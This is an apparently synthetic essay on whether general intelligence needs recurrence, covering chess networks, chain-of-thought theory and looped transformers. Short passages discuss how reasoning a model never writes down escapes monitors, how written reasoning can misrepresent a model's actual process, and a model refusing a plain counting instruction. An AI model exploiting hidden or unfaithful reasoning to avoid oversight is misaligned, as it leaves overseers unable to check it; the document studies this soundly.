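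They first altered the network's internal activity on particular squares and measured the effect on its output. Activity on the square where the player's next move would end, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important for choosing the current move. They then found attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between squares, that seemed to connect a move with its consequences. One of these heads carried information from later moves back to earlier ones. Finally, they trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal vectors, and it was right 92% of the time.

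These three findings are good evidence against the view that a feedforward network can only match a position to similar ones from training. On the tested puzzles, the network works out part of what will happen next. But a search does more than follow one promising line. It also generates other lines, compares them and uses the comparison to decide what to examine next, and the findings don't show the network doing that. They therefore support a weak version of the commenter's objection, that some useful planning fits into 15 layers, but leave the stronger version open.

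A network can also compute the right move and then not play it. Miłosz and colleagues describe experiments by Sandmann and others on a related Leela network, where the middle layers often settled on a puzzle's winning move and the last layer then replaced it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which analyses the same network as Jenner and colleagues, likewise argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues also report that when the Chessformer network failed, it ranked the correct move second 71% of the time. Many of its errors may therefore come from how it weighs moves rather than from having too few layers.

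Researchers have also found signs of internal planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. But the best-known of these agents is a recurrent network, so results from it don't show what a feedforward network can do. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes training a chess model to look ahead without a hand-written search, but the model uses diffusion, so it still makes repeated passes.

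### Chess players in a hurry

Millidge says people also use both kinds of optimisation, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. Chess is one way to measure how much each contributes, because a player with very little time has to rely mostly on trained judgement.

Burns (2004), in *The effects of speed on skilled chess performance*, compared players' ordinary ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. This suggests that much of the difference in skill between strong and weak players comes from what they can do quickly.

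Chess players could rank in the same order in blitz as in slow games even if they all played far worse at speed, so a similar ranking doesn't show that slow thought adds little. Blitz also leaves time for many steps of thought. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds a move, enough for 1,500 neural steps in a row at 5 milliseconds each, so blitz isn't the human equivalent of a network's single pass.

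Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a simpler game where players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a model of tree search to people's moves and found that stronger players planned further ahead. If expertise replaced search, we would expect stronger players to plan less far ahead. People seem to be more like the Leela engine, which kept searching after a better network made it stronger.

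### Language models that answer at once

For a language model, the closest equivalent to playing without search is answering without a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers measure this ability with a no-CoT time horizon. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model answer each task immediately, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a three-minute horizon would correctly answer about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three minutes.

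Such a figure would most directly test the claim that depth and training can replace search outside games, but it would be easy to misread. A model may have memorised the answer, or a fact that removes most of the work. A task that takes a person ten minutes may consist of many independent steps, which a network can do in parallel. If the answer is long, the model can work through the problem in its opening words, so the test no longer measures a single pass. The time a person takes is also a poor guide to serial depth, since people spend some of it reading and checking.

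No-CoT horizons also matter to people who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour, because they can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The open questions in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post about OpenAI's model Astra, include what Astra's no-CoT horizon is and whether that horizon is a sudden jump from earlier OpenAI models.

The depth of the leading networks has changed much less than their abilities. The same post quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said that the depth of computation in the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If OpenAI's models have become much better at answering immediately since then, most of the improvement must come from each layer doing more useful computation. Pachocki's statement also suggests that OpenAI hasn't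 relied on very deep single passes to solve hard problems. The post's interpretation is that today's models are too shallow to do complex tasks without a chain of thought.

Depth only limits how long a chain of steps could be. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* therefore offers its measure as a proxy for how much unwritten serial thinking a model can do. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how much models actually plan by probing the models' internal vectors during several kinds of task. They found that the models mostly moved from one step to the next without a precise plan for the whole chain of reasoning, a pattern the paper calls a "myopic horizon".

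This differs from what Jenner and colleagues found in chess, perhaps because the models were trained differently. Leela's network has to imitate a search in one pass, so looking ahead helps it. A language model can write down one step and work out the next one later, so it has less need to work out the whole route in advance. If that is right, the short horizon doesn't show how far a language model could plan without writing out steps if training required it.

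*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. A network with 270 million weights that writes out no reasoning plays much better than these models. A network trained on billions of solved examples of one kind of problem can therefore outperform a general model that reasons before answering but has had much less practice on that problem.

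### Problems that nobody has solved

All these networks learned from answers that already existed, but a new discovery has no solved example to learn from. Millidge illustrates this with the idea of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A model trained on today's text learns what today's writers would produce, so improving it brings its output closer to present-day speculation about the future, which may well be wrong. Direct optimisation doesn't have this limit. A chess program with the rules and enough computation can find a winning move that nobody has played.

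One reply is that the solved examples don't have to come from people. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and became stronger than its champion-beating predecessor because it made its own examples. But it made them by searching, and used the output of each round of search in the next. The final network can do without some of that search, but the system needed it to produce the network. AlphaGo Zero could also check its results exactly, since the rules of Go determine who has won, while Saccheri had no such test of whether his strange theorems were worth keeping.

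A better reply is that general skills transfer to new problems. A mathematician who proves a new theorem mostly uses old techniques, and a network might learn those techniques from solved problems and combine them in a new way. Networks already do something like this in chess. Nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, and Ruoss and colleagues' network still chooses good moves in such positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that such networks can combine what they have learned even in positions unlike those in their training data.

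This kind of transfer may cover the exploratory work that Boden thinks makes up most original art and science. It is weaker evidence about discoveries that change the rules or the standard of success, because every chess position has the same rules and goal as the training examples.

Miłosz and colleagues tested how far a network can improve beyond the search it learned from. They trained the Chessformer network further on games against itself, with one pass per move and no search. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version's accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, while the gain in playing strength was at most about 17 points. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. The further-trained network still failed every puzzle for which the original had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

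The explanation is that this kind of training adjusts the network according to the results of the moves it tries, so the network can't learn that a move is good if it almost never tries it. A search that deliberately explores unlikely moves can find the good ones and turn them into training examples. But the experiment doesn't establish a general limit, because it ran for only 2,000 steps and a penalty kept the best versions of the network close to the original.

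The same experiments included a network trained directly on puzzle solutions. It solved the most puzzles, 96.8%, but this training lowered its rating in actual play by about 258 points, even though finding a winning combination and playing a good game seem like closely related skills. Broader training might avoid this, but anyone who relies on training with solved problems to handle unsolved ones has to show that the skill carries over.

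The computation needed for amortisation also counts against using it alone for discovery. Generating the examples for the Stockfish-trained network took as much computation as searching about 500 million positions for 1.5 seconds each. That can be worthwhile in chess, where people will play billions more positions. But a particular theory needs to be discovered only once, so training a system on a huge number of similar problems to find it in one pass does not save any later searches for it.

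The judgement needed along the way, such as which line of proof looks promising or which experiment is worth running, does get used many times. A network can learn that judgement from old problems and apply it at every step of a new one, as the search systems used in mathematics do. It may then need far fewer steps than a beginner would. The number of steps depends on how much the new problem shares with the old ones. For the part that is new, the system still has to try things and learn from the results, either one at a time or, if the problem allows, in parallel.

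## Chain of thought as a loop through written text

A language model can try things and learn from the results by writing down its attempts and their results and reading them back. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, tackle hard problems this way. If text can carry enough steps that build on earlier ones, then even if AGI needs a loop, the loop may not have to be inside the network.

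### From the top layer back to the bottom

Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest possible chain has 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 dependent layer steps.

A longer question doesn't lengthen this chain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that extra input makes the computation wider, and that only a token the model produces and reads back makes it deeper. Real chains fall well short of a million useful steps, because many tokens only finish a phrase that was already determined.

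The text channel is narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, while a vector of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers has 160,000 bits, about 9,100 times as many. A chain of 10,000 tokens carries at most 176,000 bits, about 10% more than one such vector.

But the model rereads the whole text on every pass, so its written memory keeps growing. The vectors from earlier passes also remain available, so layers 61 to 100 can still use anything that layer 60 worked out earlier. Only results that need another pass through all the layers have to go through a token. How much this limit matters depends on the task. The five cups from the earlier example have 120 possible arrangements, which take less than 7 bits to record, so one token can hold the positions of all five, but a half-formed idea for a machine might take pages to write down.

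### What written steps add in theory

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. Let TIME(t) be the problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that a transformer can solve with t written steps, where t may grow with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

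TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

The left half means a transformer can imitate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens. The right half means an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in not much more than t² steps. If t is a fixed power of n, both ends lie within P, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

| Written steps | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
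|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, and probably not path-finding in graphs or circuit evaluation |
| Proportional to n | Tracking the cups, or any system with a fixed number of states, at every length |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a path connects two points in a graph |
| Any fixed power of n | Everything in P |

A language model can only add to its text, unlike a Turing machine, which can overwrite its tape. In *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, Garrison (2024) describes how a growing record can serve the same purpose as an overwritable tape. Each entry gives a position on the tape, the symbol written there and the time of writing. To read a position, the system looks up its latest entry. Attention is well suited to such lookups, and Merrill and Sabharwal designed a component that finds exact matches. They describe each written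 token as "a kind of recurrent state".

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, even if each gate depends on the last. It writes the output of one gate per token, and each later pass looks up the values it needs. They also trained transformers on circuit evaluation and two other tasks that theorists think are serial. Shallow networks solved these tasks with a chain of thought, while networks without one needed many layers or failed.

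With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can compute anything a computer can. Garrison argues that any system has this power if it can repeatedly update a state and reliably recall its history. Real models have a maximum text length, and their recall is imperfect. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without an error. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 37%. A long chain is therefore of little use unless the model makes almost no mistakes or can find and fix them.

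The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses idealised attention and a slightly modified transformer. They think running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical.

### How many steps a problem needs

Other theorems set a minimum length for the chain. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at only one position. One problem they considered was parity, which is whether a string of n bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They proved that if the chain is much shorter than the string, fixing some of the bits in the right way makes the model's answer independent of the rest. But flipping any of the remaining bits changes the parity, so the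 model must get some strings wrong. The chain therefore has to grow at least in proportion to n. They proved similar bounds for multiplication, finding the median of a list and finding paths in graphs.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assumed instead that only a fixed amount of information can cross from one part of the text to another in each step. Under this assumption, at least three problems need chains proportional to the input:

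- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros;
- finding two numbers in a list that, together with the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number;
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

Some problems need far fewer steps. If each entry in a list gives the number of another entry, following 20 such links takes about 20 tokens, even in a list of a million entries.

The researchers then gave the three problems to GPT-5.2, with inputs of up to 101 items or graph points. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew, but with reasoning turned on it was nearly perfect and used tokens roughly in proportion to the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest inputs for the first two problems, but was right only about 75% of the time on the first. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it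 to count the 1s step by step, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total.

A model may do much better with a chain of thought even when the task doesn't need many dependent steps, so these results aren't evidence about serial depth. A single threshold gate can decide which of two symbols is more common, so that problem is in TC⁰, as are parity and multiplication. A chain helps with these problems because a transformer has trouble gathering all the information at once, or learning a rule in which every bit matters.

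The minimum chain lengths are practical for these problems, but none of the theorems covers discovery. Tomlinson and colleagues note that NP-hard problems, which include many searches through exponentially many candidates, have no polynomial-length chains unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt. Writing lets a model take many steps in a row, but it still needs good judgement about which candidates to try.

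### Learning to check and backtrack

A model trained only to predict text tends to write solutions like those people publish, with the false starts removed. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make models reason for longer. This training adjusts a model's weights according to a score, or reward, for its output.

In one common method, called GRPO, the model writes several chains for the same problem. A checker looks at each final answer and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each chain then receives

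advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 chains are right, each right chain has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong chain has about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right chains more likely and those in the wrong chains less likely.

Training doesn't identify which steps helped. Suppose the model gets the right answer 60% of the time when it works straight through a problem, and 70% when it stops to check its work. Words that begin a check will then appear more often in successful chains than in failed ones, so training makes them more common. The same happens with words that abandon a failing approach. Checks and fresh attempts add tokens, so the chains get longer even though training doesn't reward length.

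The best-known public example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct final answers in a required format, without giving it worked solutions at this stage. During training, the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

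A chain of thought is an adaptive search when it tries one method and uses that method's failure to choose another. The text loop can therefore supply both the kind of search in premise 2 and the dependent steps in premise 3. But longer chains aren't always better. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Feng and others that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

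### Taking the chain away

OpenAI doesn't publish the architecture of models such as GPT-5.2, so outsiders can't rule out a loop inside them. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are better evidence because anyone can inspect their published designs. Both pass each token once through an ordinary stack of layers, so any loop in their reasoning has to run through the text they generate.

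He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with meaningless filler, and forced the model to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and by 69 on the 2025 AIME.

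They also cut Qwen3-32B's chains short on the 2024 AIME and recorded how often the part they kept already stated the answer.

| Share of the chain kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept part states the answer | 15.8% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Model answers correctly | 13.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The model seldom got a problem right before the answer appeared in its text, so it probably had not computed most of the answers at the start and then written the chain to justify them. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of a finished chain, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. The sentences may still have depended on one another when the model wrote them.

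The AIME results don't rule out solving these problems in a single pass. The models had learned to answer after a long chain of thought, so forcing them to answer immediately puts them at a disadvantage. Nobody knows the best score a network of that depth could reach.

Theory gives a clearer prediction for another of their tasks, working out an object's final orientation after a series of rotations. There are 60 possible orientations, and the problem has the same structure as tracking the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that learned to write the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing. Networks without a chain could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

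Large reasoning models did surprisingly badly on the same problem in words. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no Qwen3 model tested got more than 7.5% right. He and colleagues treat a similar decline in chains of at most 2,048 tokens as a consequence of their theorem about depth. But twelve rotations need only twelve lookups, and 2,048 tokens leave about 170 for each. The loop gave the models enough depth, so they probably failed because they made mistakes or used their tokens badly.

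### Hours of work

The tasks discussed so far take people minutes or, at most, a few hours. METR measures longer ones with its 50% time horizon, which works like the no-CoT horizon except that models can write out their reasoning and use tools. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase is still about fiftyfold.

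If Pachocki's statement about the depth of OpenAI's current models also holds for GPT-5, extra layers explain very little of the increase. Longer chains of thought and repeated tool use are likely explanations for the rest, though better training also makes each step more useful.

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results therefore don't show whether a text loop can sustain a year of research. A task that takes a person a long time may also contain many short, independent parts, so the time horizon doesn't measure serial depth.

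### Does someone have to supply the steps?

*(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*, an essay by Chaubard, accepts that language models can loop when people use them, but argues that they must also loop during training. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from text that someone else has written, a method called teacher forcing, so it is never trained on its own intermediate results. Chaubard concludes that someone has to break each task down into steps for the model, and that more computation won't help with problems whose steps nobody knows.

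This is a fair description of learning from existing text, but not of reinforcement learning on final answers. In that kind of training, the model writes thousands of tokens, each depending on its own earlier ones, before it receives a reward, so the loop runs during training. The learning signal is crude because it marks whole chains as better or worse and can't trace an error back through the loop. Even so, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length from rewards for its final answers, without worked solutions to the problems.

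R1-Zero refutes only part of the argument, because its base model had already been trained on a huge amount of human text, including worked solutions and people correcting themselves. He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on their small transformers, but only after training them on supplied chains of thought. Nobody has to supply the steps for each new problem, but these experiments don't show that a model could learn to reason in text without any human examples.

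Chaubard thinks reinforcement learning can reuse the programs a model already knows but "will never learn a new way to prove theorems". His example is a world where the only known sorting method is bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. A model trained on bubble sort, he says, would never come up with merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges them.

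For a list of 1,000 numbers, bubble sort can take 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort takes fewer than 9,000. If training rewards only a correctly sorted list, both methods earn the reward, so there is little pressure on a model to switch from bubble sort. But suppose the chain of thought has room for only 300,000 comparisons. A model that splits the list once, bubble-sorts the two halves and merges them needs at most 250,499, so it can still earn the reward. If the limit then falls to 150,000, the model has to split the halves again, which lowers the maximum to 126,497. Each change brings the model closer to merge sort without anyone having to demonstrate it.

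This is a thought experiment, and it works only if the model sometimes tries splitting the list. If it never does, no reward can reinforce the idea. When trained without search, the Chessformer network likewise failed to learn moves it almost never tried. Chaubard is right that this kind of training can get stuck in familiar methods, but "never" is too strong.

He also asks how to train a model on a problem whose answer is unknown, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics. Training requires a way to check answers, but they need not be known in advance. A program that checks formal proofs can reward a proof that nobody has seen before. No such program exists for judging whether a new scientific theory is worth developing, so his objection is stronger for scientific theories.

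### Thoughts that don't fit into words

Chaubard also objects that some intermediate results don't fit into tokens. He mentions visual simulation and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who couldn't explain where his answers came from and said that a god gave them to him.

In theory, a narrow channel makes reasoning longer but not impossible. Tomlinson and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any problem a computer can solve can be broken into steps that each move only a fixed amount of information, if the chain can be long enough. However, the chain could become extremely long. Writing out all 160,000 bits of a large vector would take at least 9,100 tokens, so a loop that needed the whole vector in each of 1,000 rounds would take more than nine million tokens.

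Nobody knows how much of such a vector each round of a hard problem requires. Writing was enough to pass mathematics from one generation to the next, but each mathematician also thought privately between written lines. Between tokens, a language model has only the computation in its layers, which may be too little for some kinds of imagination.

### Meaningless tokens

Some models answer better when researchers add dots, numbers or unrelated words before the answer. If meaningless text helps, the content of a chain of thought might matter less than its length.

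Three papers have measured these gains. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found gains of up to 13 points. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi improved from 27.3% to 35.6% on adding two recalled facts when it had 50 counting tokens.

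Filler tokens let the model work on the question at more positions in parallel, but they don't make the computation deeper. The researchers chose the tokens in advance, so no result from the top layer returns to the bottom. *Reading Between the Dots* reports no gain when the filler comes before the question, as we would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B with some multiplication problems when they prevented the filler positions from attending to the question.

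Filler is a poor substitute for a written chain when a task needs the content of earlier steps. In Amiri and colleagues' idealised transformer, solving parity takes a written chain with length proportional to n, but a chain of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of n. In He and colleagues' tests, models lost 52 to 82 points when filler replaced their chains. Those tests used different tasks from the filler studies, but extra length can't account for most of what a chain contributes on hard mathematics.

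### Reasoning that doesn't match the text

A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes write a justification after the fact, and that their answers can stay the same when researchers shorten the chain or insert errors. Baherwani and colleagues cite a finding that researchers can sometimes read the final answer from a model's internal vectors well before it becomes apparent in the text.

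This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors AI systems by reading their reasoning. It matters less for recurrence, which requires the text to carry results from one pass to the next but not to explain the model's reasoning accurately. A student may need a page of scribbled sums to get an answer and still give a misleading account of the method. The theorems of He and colleagues likewise don't assume that people can understand the chain.

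If changing part of the chain doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that part for that question. The same model may still need its chain for a harder question. As a practical test, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

### The case for keeping the steps outside

Nwadike and colleagues go further, arguing that written or otherwise visible steps are a better basis for reasoning of variable length than a loop inside the network. They define reasoning as a search in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. A single pass through the network cannot add another thousand steps when a problem needs them. Internal loops can add steps, but developers usually cap the number because training is most efficient when every example takes the same amount of computation.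 A written chain can continue until the model ends it.

Written chains have limits too, since every model has a maximum text length and users pay for each token. Generating text is also slow, like running a loop, because each step has to wait for the last. Written chains save time mainly when a model learns from existing text, because it can process all the tokens at once. That advantage largely disappears when the model writes its own chains during reinforcement learning.

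Their case for checking the steps is stronger. A program can run code a model wrote, test a line of algebra or verify a proof, and the model can use the result in its next attempt. But they accept that reasoning can take place without an outward trace, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech did not reduce his ability to reason.

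## Loops inside the network

A looped transformer sends its internal vectors back through the same layers before it chooses the next token, so it doesn't have to reduce the result of each round to a token, as a chain of thought does. The argument for an internal loop still needs support for its sixth premise, that written text cannot carry the steps. Internal loops would support that premise if they let models do things that neither longer text nor more layers could achieve.

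### Twenty-two blocks, run twice

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes one of the simplest examples. It is a small language model with 22 layers, or blocks. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, explains how it works:

1. The program splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector.
2. The vectors pass through blocks 1 to 22 in order, as in any transformer.
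3. The vectors that come out of block 22 go back into block 1 and pass through all 22 blocks again.
4. The model uses the result of the second pass to score every token in the vocabulary.

The second pass uses the same weights as the first but starts from different vectors, so it does new work. Each token goes through 44 block applications, although the model stores only 22 blocks. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a similar loop with the equation

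z₍ₜ₊₁₎ = F(x + zₜ), starting from z₀ = 0,

where F is the whole stack of layers, x is the input and zₜ is the result after t passes. Adding x each time keeps the original text available to every pass. The paper warns that a looped stack isn't equivalent to one with the same number of separate layers. In a loop, one set of weights has to do the work of several.

The loop saves weights but not computation or working memory. Running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once, and training also has to work back through both passes. While a transformer generates text, it keeps a KV cache, which stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token in every block so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The second pass produces different keys and values, so the cache is as large as for a 44-block model. The Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache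 between the two passes, which halved the memory but consistently gave smaller gains. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) reports that on Apple computers the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory, and that the model remained unsuitable for agent tasks even after five bug fixes. Processing the input in chunks then made room for 2.7 times as much text.

The extra depth helps more on some tasks than on others. When each step of a computation needs the result of the one before, doubling the depth doubles the number of steps the network can carry out. It can help much more with tracking shuffled cups, because pairs of swaps can be combined. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 22 layers can track 16 swaps and 44 can track 512, assuming that one set of weights can serve both passes. But an ordinary 44-block network made from two copies of the 22 blocks would compute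 exactly the same thing. With only two passes, then, looping reduces the number of weights to store but doesn't give the model any ability that a feedforward network lacks.

### Which blocks to repeat, and when to stop

Designers can repeat parts of the stack instead of the whole. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also considers running each block several times before moving on to the next, and repeating only the middle blocks. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) repeats the middle blocks and cites two 2025 papers that found this particularly effective. This is probably because the first layers of a language model turn tokens into an internal representation and the last layers turn that representation into a prediction, and neither job needs repeating.

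The Nanbeige model always makes two passes. The Universal Transformer, which introduced the idea in 2018, could use a different number for each token. After every pass, a small trained function produced a halting probability for each token, and the token stopped once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a token that received 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would stop after the third pass.

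Ouro, a family of models that ByteDance released in 2025, has a similar exit gate. One version can run a stack of 48 blocks up to four times, for a maximum of 192 block applications. But Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, points out that the published code runs every pass before selecting which result to use, so exiting early saves no time. Another 2025 design, Mixture-of-Recursions, trains a small router that sends some tokens through the loop more times than others, depending on their context.

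Adaptive halting could make a loop more than a compact way to store a deep stack of layers. If a model could run ten passes on an easy problem and a million on a hard one, the equivalent feedforward network would be too large to build. In practice, all these designs limit the number of passes, usually to a small number.

### Carrying vectors from one token to the next

A classic recurrent network carries a vector forward from each token to the next. The Nanbeige model instead makes a second pass over the tokens it already has. This makes the stack deeper, but the output of the second pass at one token still reaches block 1 at the next token only through the word the model chose.

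*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, which replaces that channel by feeding the last layer's vector back in as the next input. Training began with written chains of thought and gradually replaced the written steps with these vectors. With the small model GPT-2, Coconut scored 34.1% on school word problems, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering immediately. On a task that required finding a route through a network of logical statements, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. So keeping the full vector beat writing the steps down when the model had to keep several routes open, but not on ordinary arithmetic. Coconut also needed written chains to learn from, so its success doesn't show that a model can acquire this kind of reasoning without text.

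A more recent design, the Full-bandwidth transformer (August 2026), combines the two channels. According to Raschka, it mixes the previous token's final vector with the newly chosen word before each forward pass. On competition mathematics, a base model with a billion weights produced shorter chains of thought and was at least as accurate. The chains were no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the chains as much.

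### Up to 64 rounds

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative public experiment with long internal loops. The model has 3.5 billion weights and only eight distinct layers. Two layers process the input, a core of four layers runs in a loop, and two more produce the prediction. The core receives the original input again in every round. With 32 rounds, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 rounds, 260.

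They trained the model on about 800 billion tokens and varied the number of rounds at random, so that it would learn to work with different amounts of computation. Whoever runs the model can then choose the number of rounds. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Rounds | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 49.1% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
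| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 28.0% | 35.2% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 43.5% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |

Going from four rounds to eight added between 7 and 16 points, but going from 16 to 32 added less than one. On school mathematics and programming, extra rounds helped for longer. The number of useful rounds also grew with the amount of material in the prompt. On the harder science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 rounds with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one, and about 32 with 25 to 50.

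To isolate the effect of the loop, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of school word problems and the twin 1.8%. But with 32 rounds, the looped model applied about 16 times as many layers per token. The comparison therefore shows that extra computation through a loop helps, but not that a loop is the best way to use it.

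A rough comparison with ordinary models is less favourable. Training the looped model took nearly as much computation per token as training a transformer with 32 billion weights. It trained on 0.8 trillion tokens, so its total training computation, estimated as weights times tokens, was close to that of OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 solved 61.9% of the word problems, and the finished looped model solved 34.8%. The gap may have little to do with looping, since OLMo 2 had five times as much text and better-chosen data, but 32 rounds of internal computation didn't make up for that difference in data.

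Geiping and colleagues also tracked how the internal vectors changed from round to round. Many tokens' vectors settled at a fixed point, after which further rounds computed almost nothing new. Others, often those for tokens in important parts of a question, moved in repeating orbits. When the researchers set the model to stop as soon as two successive rounds gave nearly the same prediction, it took about 3.5 more rounds on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. So the number of rounds seems to measure how long a prediction takes to settle rather than how many reasoning steps a problem needs, and a loop of 64 rounds may contain far fewer than 64 useful ones. Extra passes in a diffusion model may likewise only refine an answer it has nearly reached.

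### Loops that don't help

A loop helps little unless the network learns during training to use it. One of Geiping and colleagues' early training runs failed because the model learned to ignore the result of the previous round. It predicted text equally well with one round and with 32. The team had to change how the network scaled its vectors and slow its learning before extra rounds helped.

Repeating layers in a network that has never trained with a loop can be much worse than useless. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun and colleagues replaced a range of middle layers in existing language models with copies of a single middle layer, without retraining. This damaged the models more than skipping those layers altogether. The middle layers evidently do different jobs even though they work on similar vectors. (Their experiment replaced layers, so it doesn't rule out gains from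 adding a second pass through a whole group.)

Extra passes can also hurt a model that did learn to loop. Ouro was trained with four passes, and its benchmark scores fell when it ran for more. Geiping and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the number of passes in training, but their model gained little from the later passes on most tasks. None of the language models discussed here improves steadily on every task as its loop runs longer.

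### Tiny networks for puzzles

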